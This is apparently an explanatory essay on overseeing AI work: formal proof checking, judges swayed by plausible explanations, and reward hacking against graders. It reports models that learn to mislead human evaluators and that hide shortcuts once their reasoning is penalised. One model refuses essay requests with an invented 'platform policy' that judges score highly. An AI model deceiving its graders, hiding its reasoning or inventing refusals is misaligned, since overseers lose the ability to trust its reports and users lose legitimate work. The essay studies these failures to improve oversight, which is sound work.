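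Accepting a theorem this way is different from understanding it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. By his standard, he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem holds can accept a lower standard. Lean is much more dependable than a human or AI grader, although it has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through.

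What Lean settles is that the formal statement follows from the rules. It cannot tell whether that statement means what people think it means. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed but should never accept a proof of it, so someone would notice this particular mistake as soon as they tried to prove it.

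A mistake in formalizing a theorem is more dangerous if it makes the theorem easier to prove. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors (for example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). If a mistake in the formal definition meant that no number could satisfy it, every claim about all perfect numbers would be trivially true. Lean would then accept a short proof of a famous open problem about them, and every step would be valid.

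Someone also has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims to prove. Xena reports that 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. An overseer who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the proof of the conjecture itself had been checked.

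Even when the formal theorem is the right one, a Lean check may not cover the paper's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who plans to reuse the written argument, which remains unchecked, but not to an overseer who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true.

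Reading the formal statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would quickly spot the mistake in the Fermat example. But understanding a statement also requires understanding the definitions it relies on, and research mathematics can need a great many. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of a Lean library that AI wrote.

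As of November 2026, the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had gone through, since a wrong definition would often make such a precise theorem false and so impossible to prove. That is good evidence against mistakes like the one in the Fermat example, but not against a definition that makes the theorem too easy. A person who understands the mathematics therefore still has to read those 5,600 lines.

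## Judges shown a plausible explanation for a wrong answer

Human and AI judges are strongly influenced by how convincing an argument sounds, unlike the proof checker Lean, because they often have little else to go on. A language model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so reading the argument may only make a judge more willing to agree, without helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

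### The same answer with and without an explanation

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JUPE, a benchmark that measures how an explanation affects a judge's verdict. Each item has an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The image might be a chart of income in several countries, and the question might be which country finished second from the bottom. An AI judge that can read images rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without an answer key. Cai and colleagues then gave the judge the same item with an explanation attached and checked whether the verdict changed.

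The main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, got 84 right and 96 wrong. It wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words for its answers. Some were plain justifications, others were chains of thought (the reasoning the model produced along with the answer), and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. As controls, the judges also saw a generic explanation that could have accompanied any answer, and a chain of thought taken from a different question.

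| What came with the answer (average of 14 judges) | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judges accepted about 70% of wrong answers that came with a plain justification, compared with 58% without one. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Techniques that used more rhetoric did not sway the judges more, and threats worked about as well as including a lot of information.

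A plausible explanation led judges to accept 36 to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect". An empty explanation led them to accept only 10%, so random variation between runs explains little of the change.

The judges also rejected only about half as many right answers as before, so overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen little sign that the judges were catching fewer errors. One judge, Google's Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it caught fewer errors.

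### Worse judgment or a lower bar?

Cai and colleagues analyzed these changes with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how inclined the judge is to say yes. Imagine that every answer strikes the judge as wrong to some degree, and that the judge rejects any answer above a certain level. *Discriminability*, written *d*′, measures how far apart right and wrong answers are in the judge's impression. The *criterion*, written *c*, measures how readily the judge rejects. The formulas are

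*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ [*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A higher *d*′ means better judgment, and a lower *c* means a judge who accepts more readily.

Suppose that explanations change a judge's rejection rates like this:

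| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40% | 10% | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 | −0.77 |
| With explanations | 30% | 6% | −0.52 − (−1.55) = 1.03 | −1.04 |

The judge is as good as before at telling right from wrong, but it has become readier to accept both.

In JUPE, the criterion moved toward acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges, by an average of 0.39 to 0.45 depending on the kind of explanation. Average discriminability rose by less than 0.1, which is indistinguishable from no change, but the margin of error is wide enough to allow a modest gain or loss.

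How much a lower bar for accepting answers matters depends on how the overseer uses the verdicts. In screening, more wrong answers get through. If half of all answers are right, the average rates in the table imply that 57% of accepted answers are right without explanations and 55% with plain justifications. Rejections become slightly more informative, since the share of rejected answers that are wrong rises from 65% to 70%. When the overseer is picking the best answer, a lower bar does no harm if it helps every candidate equally, because the ranking stays the same. But a candidate with a better-written explanation than the others could gain an undeserved lead.

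If explanations make judges too lenient, an overseer could in principle correct for this by raising the standard for accepting an answer. Cai and colleagues tried this with ten judges by adding one sentence to the instructions. Without the added sentence, the judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers shown without explanations and 24.4% of those shown with persuasive explanations. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate with persuasive explanations to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them raised it by less than one percentage point.

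The effect of the conservative instruction also varied widely between judges. One judge's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, while another's fell from 12.5% to 11.5%. Without an answer key, an overseer could not tell which effect the instruction had.

Judges caught more wrong answers when the explanation was hidden than they did under any of these instructions, but the share of right answers they rejected also doubled. A judge can work without the explanation only if there is something else to examine, such as an image. The council member sees only an estimated change in the crime rate, and so could not judge it without the explanation.

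### What the judges were responding to

The controls suggest that the judges read the explanations. An empty explanation about as long as the others made them slightly stricter, so they were not just rewarding length. An explanation from another question made them reject far more answers, including more than half of the right ones. The judges seem to have treated an explanation that fit the answer as evidence for the answer. A mismatch is a reasonable warning sign, but a model can easily write an explanation that fits a wrong answer.

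Persuasive explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers even on questions they could usually answer correctly. Cai and colleagues took 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, and had GPT-5.4 mini invent plausible wrong answers to them. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they came without explanations and 77% when they came with persuasive ones. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered all 70 questions correctly by itself, but its rejection rate still fell by about six percentage points.

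In the main test, two judges rejected more wrong answers when shown an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% without an explanation and slightly more with one. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% without an explanation and between 34% and 39% with one, and it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, an empty explanation also improved Luna's ability to do this, so much of the gain may not have come from the arguments. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, a plain justification lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

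The results give some reason to expect that stronger judges would be misled less. Open models lost about 20 percentage points on average in the main test, while the four proprietary models that were swayed lost between 4 and 13. Today's best models are more capable than any of the 14 tested, and Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. More reasoning may not help, though. Six open models that wrote out their reasoning before judging still rated wrong answers 8 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the answers came with explanations. The increase was largest, at 20 to 23 points, when the explanation and answer formed a single response, which is how AI systems usually present them.

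JUPE covers only questions about images, where the judge can check the explanation against the image itself. On the council member's question, the explanation is most of the evidence, so a judge should give it more weight and will probably be easier to mislead when the explanation is wrong.

### Persuasive language in wrong mathematics

In mathematics, a judge can check the argument itself, so remarks about how good it is should carry no weight. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such remarks affect AI judges' scores. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six collections, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. They added sentences that contained no mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution or that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen AI judges, all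 now old, scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

Among the four judges reported in detail, the largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when an appeal to the judge's past decisions raised GPT-3.5's average score on one set of wrong solutions from 3.88 to 4.19. Two techniques together raised another model's scores by up to 10.6%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the evidence for GPT-4o is mixed. The techniques lowered its scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and claims that most people agreed with the solution always lowered them.

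Even without added persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave wrong solutions a high average score of about 4 out of 5, and even GPT-4o gave them around 3. Some of that may be fair partial credit, but an overseer would have gained more from a judge that found the errors than from one that ignored flattery.

Persuasion also affected comparisons between answers. When one model judged pairs of solutions to 100 problems, the first solution won 36% of the time. That rose to 42% when only the first solution appealed to the judge's past decisions, an advantage that can distort the choice of the best answer. Telling the model to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the bias worse, because it included the persuasive sentences in its own justification.

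These appeals are crude, and a careful judge could learn to disregard them. The ordinary justifications in JUPE are harder to guard against because they contain nothing obviously out of place. The model that wrote them had not been trained to persuade the judge, and such training can make rationales more misleading.

### People advised by an assistant that is always wrong

People usually consult the same assistant many times, so they might learn to distrust one that keeps giving bad advice. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half as big as it will be on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting.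 In the experiments with students, participants got about half the questions right.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant by text message and answered them again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to defend. It defended the right answer to all of the first four questions for some participants and the wrong answer to all four for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

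The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the assistant. The fifth and last question was one the participant had answered correctly, so the assistant had to argue for a wrong answer. Participants' confidence in their correct answers averaged 95%. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was supposedly correct. The table shows how many people switched to the wrong answer.

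| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Only people who received feedback learned to discount the bad assistant. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. The gap was even smaller in the second experiment, where nobody received feedback and the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

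After a conversation, 42% of participants across the third experiment gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of, compared with 17% after seeing a bare answer. Part of the difference may come from friendliness or flattery rather than the argument itself.

Arguments sometimes helped people tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment, when participants without feedback disagreed with the assistant on the first four questions, its arguments changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Bare answers were no more persuasive when they were right. But the benefit of arguments depended on how confident people already were. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one, while the difference was about one point for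 people who were 50% confident. The council member doesn't know the answer, so she is closer to the second group.

Participants who had often rejected the bad assistant's claims in the first four conversations were also no less likely to believe it in the fifth. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

The fourth experiment replaced the assistant with another participant in some conversations. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Defending the truth seems to have helped GPT-5, the stronger arguer, less than it helped the human advisers, but this difference could be due to chance.

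Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and talked to the assistant for only a minute or two at a time, so people might be more careful with a real decision. The assistants were also instructed to defend false answers. A model that makes an honest mistake might express some doubt, which would give people a better chance of noticing the error.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones only if explanations for right answers look different to the judge from explanations for wrong ones. This may have happened in Palod and colleagues' experiment with high school graduates, where reasoning traces led people to accept many more right answers but hardly any more wrong ones. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, rose from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the traces may have made them better judges as well as more trusting. However,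 the groups were small, and most explanations have done less well. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, found that fewer than one in five rationales from GPT-3 and other early models turned a person's wrong answer into a right one.

Giving readers something they can check seems to help. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), AI fact-checkers picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and explained how they supported a verdict. These explanations did not increase people's reliance on wrong verdicts compared with no explanation.

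*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a direct measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Raising scores on this measure required adding outside information suited to the subject. A more forceful argument gives the reader nothing more to check, and may make the answer harder to judge. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that fewer people beat the AI's accuracy after reading persuasive explanations than after seeing its prediction alone.

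Pointing to evidence doesn't always help judges reject wrong answers. On JUPE's questions about everyday photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, judges rejected 50.3%. The box correctly showed that the object was in the picture, but not that it was the object the question asked about.

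A citation can mislead in the same way. Suppose the AI's page on police budgets cites a study of another city that cut its force. An aide could catch an invented or misquoted source by checking that the study exists and found what the page claims. But that check would not show that the AI had left out three studies with the opposite result, or that the other city was too different for the comparison to mean much.

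## Models trained to satisfy a grader of their reasoning

The models that wrote those explanations had not been trained to satisfy the judges who read them. But developers often train models on a grader's scores through *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well.

A model trained to satisfy a grader of its reasoning can learn to produce the signs of good work without doing the work, much as the forecasters who were scored on their process became more persuasive without giving better advice. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a grader's flaws instead of doing the task well.

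### How a fixed grader becomes less reliable

Every grader makes mistakes. If the answers being graded stay much the same, an overseer can measure the grader's error rate once and allow for it. But training a model to satisfy the grader changes the answers, so the measured rate may no longer apply.

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are plainly wrong and 1% are persuasively wrong. The grader passes 80% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasively wrong ones. In each round of training, the developer keeps the answers that pass and trains the model to produce the three kinds in the proportions that remain. After *n* rounds, right, plainly wrong and persuasively wrong answers are in the ratio

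0.30 × 0.80ⁿ : 0.69 × 0.10ⁿ : 0.01 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 32% | 11% |
| 3 | 94% | 80% | 89% |
| 10 | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| 30 | 15% | 93% | 95% |

The first three rounds of training improve the answers by removing nearly all the plain errors. After that, the answers get worse while the pass rate keeps rising. The grader stays the same and passes 95% of persuasively wrong answers throughout, but at the start only one answer in a hundred was persuasively wrong. An overseer who tested the grader before training would have found that it passed 11% of wrong answers, but could not have used that rate to predict its later performance.

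The decline happens only if persuasive errors pass more often than right answers do, so even a slight advantage for right answers would prevent it. But on a question the model cannot answer correctly, there are no right answers to reward, so persuasive errors come to dominate however well the grader recognizes a right answer. The council member's question about police budgets may well be such a question.

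A model can learn to satisfy a grader without intending to deceive anyone, much as a trait spreads in selective breeding because the breeder keeps the animals that have it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on real training runs.

### People grading a model trained for approval

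Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, because asking people to rate every answer would cost too much. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

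The first task was reading comprehension. A small model, Llama-2 7B, chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another small model wrote Python programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

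Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading comprehension. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading passages, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, to imitate the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

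| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers became hardly any more accurate. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Their errors weren't due to a lack of effort, since evaluators in the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

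The original reading model often made mistakes that exposed its wrong answers, such as defending one answer and then concluding in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

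Later work has cast serious doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) reviewed the original study's code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial but argue that the bugs are enough to threaten the study's conclusions.

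As a check on their setup, Wen and colleagues had also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing. The bugs were in the training, so they don't explain away the evaluators' mistakes. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a model trained on a bad enough reward can mislead careful readers, but weak evidence that standard training does this.

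### AI judges and a made-up policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against AI judges on tasks with no answer key, such as writing an essay. To detect reward hacking, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that played no direct part in the training, as a reference judge and treated its scores as correct.

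The reference judge scored a large collection of responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. *Non-reasoning judges* gave a score immediately. *Reasoning judges*, trained on the reference judge's own reasoning, wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Liu and colleagues then trained three small language models against the smaller judges and used the reference judge to score the models' responses to 1,000 new instructions.

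Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, as in the example with three kinds of answers. A larger training judge delayed the fall and raised the peak but did not prevent the hacking. Giving the training judge a rubric for each instruction, written by the reference judge, did not prevent it either.

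Models trained against reasoning judges seemed to do much better than those trained against non-reasoning judges. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sharply. The two kinds of judge had looked about equally good beforehand. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) agreed with the reference judge at 87.8, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion at 85.9, so a test on fixed responses would have favored the judge that was worse to train against.

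When asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to succeed, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B refused and claimed that "platform policy" forbade the request. It marked the end of its response, then added a note that it had correctly refused and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 examples, and the model used this strategy consistently across them.

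The reference judge gave these refusals high scores. Its instructions already included rules against manipulative outputs, and it still missed the pattern after Liu and colleagues added rules against this specific trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of responses in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the creative writing part of that benchmark, the model that wrote the refusals scored 89.6%, ahead of far more capable systems such as Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Another model, trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs, invented extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and mark down the other response for not meeting them.

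A person would immediately see that a refusal is not an essay, so these outputs are less worrying for human readers than the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The judges are also weaker than today's best models, and the models based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well on Arena-Hard. Most important for oversight, a small model found a weakness in much stronger judges without seeing how they worked, using only many attempts and a score for each.

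### A penalty on written reasoning

Both of those experiments rewarded what a model would give to its user. A developer can also grade the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Google once did so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly solving the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results.

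Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Yet features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

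An overseer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. Suppose that a fifth of solutions used a shortcut at the start, that shortcuts became 26% more common by the end, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it didn't take. Then a solution whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut had about a 3% chance of containing one at the start and an 11% chance at the end, so the absence of an admission had become much weaker evidence of honest work.

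The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the figures depend on how Google identified shortcuts. But Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

Grading a model's reasoning during training can destroy the reasoning's value as evidence of whether the answer is correct. A gap in the argument, an admitted guess or a forecast that doesn't fit its own reasons can all be signs that the answer is wrong. If training penalizes those signs, the model can avoid the penalty by reasoning better or by leaving the signs out, and leaving them out is often easier. The grades would rise either way, so the overseer could not tell from them which had happened.

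Training a model to satisfy a grader of its reasoning can put valuable evidence at risk. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that reading a model's written reasoning can reveal reward hacking far better than watching only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could even monitor o3-mini, a more capable model. The paper also found that adding such a monitor to the training reward can improve a model's capability and behavior when the optimization is light. So a little training against the reasoning may help, as in the early rounds of the example above, but a developer would need other evidence to know when to stop.

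The tests that deleted steps from written reasoning showed that it is an imperfect guide even when nobody penalizes it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored a paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier to leave something out. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. A model with this ability may not use it to hide anything, and none of these measurements shows how often a model's reasoning conceals why it gave an answer.

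### Grading only the final explanation

One response is to hide the model's reasoning from the grader and grade only what the model gives the user. Google's comparison of two runs directly supports this, because the model kept mentioning its shortcuts when its reasoning was hidden from the grader. But this is only one comparison, and it measured what the model wrote about shortcuts, not whether its reasoning was faithful in other ways.

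This protects the reasoning as evidence, but the model still learns to make its final explanation convincing. The arguments that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators were part of the final output. If the developer didn't show the council member the reasoning, which would be more trustworthy, she would see only the final explanation. She would then benefit from the reasoning only if someone with access to it checked it for her. That check would become less useful if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

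### Keeping a grader out of training

A developer can also hold one grader back from training and use it only to check the result. This worked for Liu and colleagues when they trained against a non-reasoning grader. The two graders' scores moved apart, which exposed the hacking and would have let a developer stop training near the peak.

Models trained against the reasoning judges also fooled the reference judge, probably because it was not independent enough. The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without it, the models still hacked their training judges but no longer fooled the reference judge. Independence is hard to guarantee, however, since GPT-4.1 had no role in the training and was still fooled.

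People exposed it by reading the outputs. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after training, even though they were in effect held-out graders, since training had used only stand-ins for them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few examples by hand can be misled in the same way. Human readers are therefore good at catching tricks that work only on machines, but less reliable at catching errors that also look right to people.

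A held-out grader can also become less independent when developers use it to choose between models. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out grader scores highest is also selecting for reasoning that the grader overrates. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training steps, but it grows with the number of versions.

### Training judges to give the right reasons

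A third approach is to build a judge that is harder to exploit because it reaches its verdicts for good reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure called *Rationale Consistency*. Human experts compare two responses to a request, choose the better one and write down why. GPT-5 then splits their explanation into separate points, such as "Response A leaves out the product's name". An AI judge compares the same two responses and lists five reasons for its own choice. Another model matches the two lists, using each of the judge's reasons at most once. For *N* comparisons, the score is

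RC = (1/*N*) Σₖ (*S*ₖ / *H*ₖ),

where *H*ₖ is the number of points the experts made in comparison *k*, and *S*ₖ is how many of them the judge also found, with partial credit for partial matches.

In one example, a user asked for ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the experts. o3 checked the lengths, noticed that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the product, and found three of the experts' four points. o3-mini praised the chosen response's emoji and its heading, which claimed that the ads were under 100 characters, but found none of the experts' points. Across the whole test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

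Wang and colleagues then trained two versions of a judge. They rewarded the first for choosing the same response as the experts. For the second, they multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons, so it needed both a correct choice and matching reasons.

| | Before training | Rewarded for choices | Rewarded for choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale Consistency, general tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
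| Rationale Consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 94% | 45% | 99% |

The two judges' choices were about equally accurate during training, but the judge rewarded only for its choices increasingly made generic remarks, such as that one response was "more detailed". It was not penalized for citing evidence, but checking the evidence took effort and brought no extra reward, so it gradually stopped checking. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, the other judge improved only slightly on its starting point, so most of the benefit may not carry over to new subjects.

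When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, the judge learned to list good reasons and then make a choice that contradicted them. This still happened in 16.5% of cases when they added the score for the reasons to the score for the choice, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied the two. They could safely reward reasoning only by tying it to a choice they could check against an answer key. DeepSeek trained its proof verifier in a similar way.

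The judge rewarded for both averaged 84.6% on two standard tests of judging, compared with 80.3% for the other judge. It also seemed to be better to train against. A language model trained with it scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the other judge, though the difference on the benchmark's harder general prompts was within the margin of error. The Arena-Hard scores offer limited reassurance, because Liu and colleagues' small model beat much stronger systems on the same benchmark by tricking the judge. Wang and colleagues did not show that their judge would withstand a model trained for long enough to find its weaknesses.

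Their method also needs experts to write good reasons for thousands of comparisons, which they acknowledge is expensive. It also treats the experts' reasons as complete, so a judge that identified a real flaw the experts had missed would get no reward for it, and could lose reward by listing it ahead of the experts' points. This is a minor problem when the experts understand the task better than the judge does. But if an AI's work is too difficult for the experts to fully understand, the flaws they miss may be the most important.

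## Critics and debaters that help the grader find errors

An assistant that looks for faults in the AI's work could help the overseer, because an expert who would never find a flaw alone may still recognize it once it is pointed out. Evidence from the forecasting archive is somewhat encouraging, since low reasoning scores identified weak forecasts much better than high scores identified excellent ones. Recchia and colleagues also describe some direct evidence from a 2022 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

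### A round of consultancy, critique and debate

Suppose an AI tells the council member that cutting the police budget would raise crime by 4%, and its main evidence is that crime rose in another city after a similar cut.

In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The council member asks whether the other city is comparable, and the AI replies that it has a similar population and income. She then accepts or rejects the estimate. If the other city also closed its drug treatment centers that year, she will probably never hear about it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who must accept or reject one model's answer, and points out that people who use AI are usually in this position.

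In *critique*, another model lists the page's faults. It reports that the treatment centers closed in the same year, so the budget cut may not explain the rise in crime. The council member might never have thought to look for this, but an aide can confirm the date in a few minutes.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The first argues that crime will rise by at least 2%, and the second argues that it won't. When the second brings up the treatment centers, the first replies that crime began rising three months before they closed. In training, each debater earns a reward when the judge chooses its answer. If a lie is harder to defend than to expose, telling the truth should be the best strategy.

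### Debate against a judge working alone

Early experiments mostly used reading comprehension. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a long story but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

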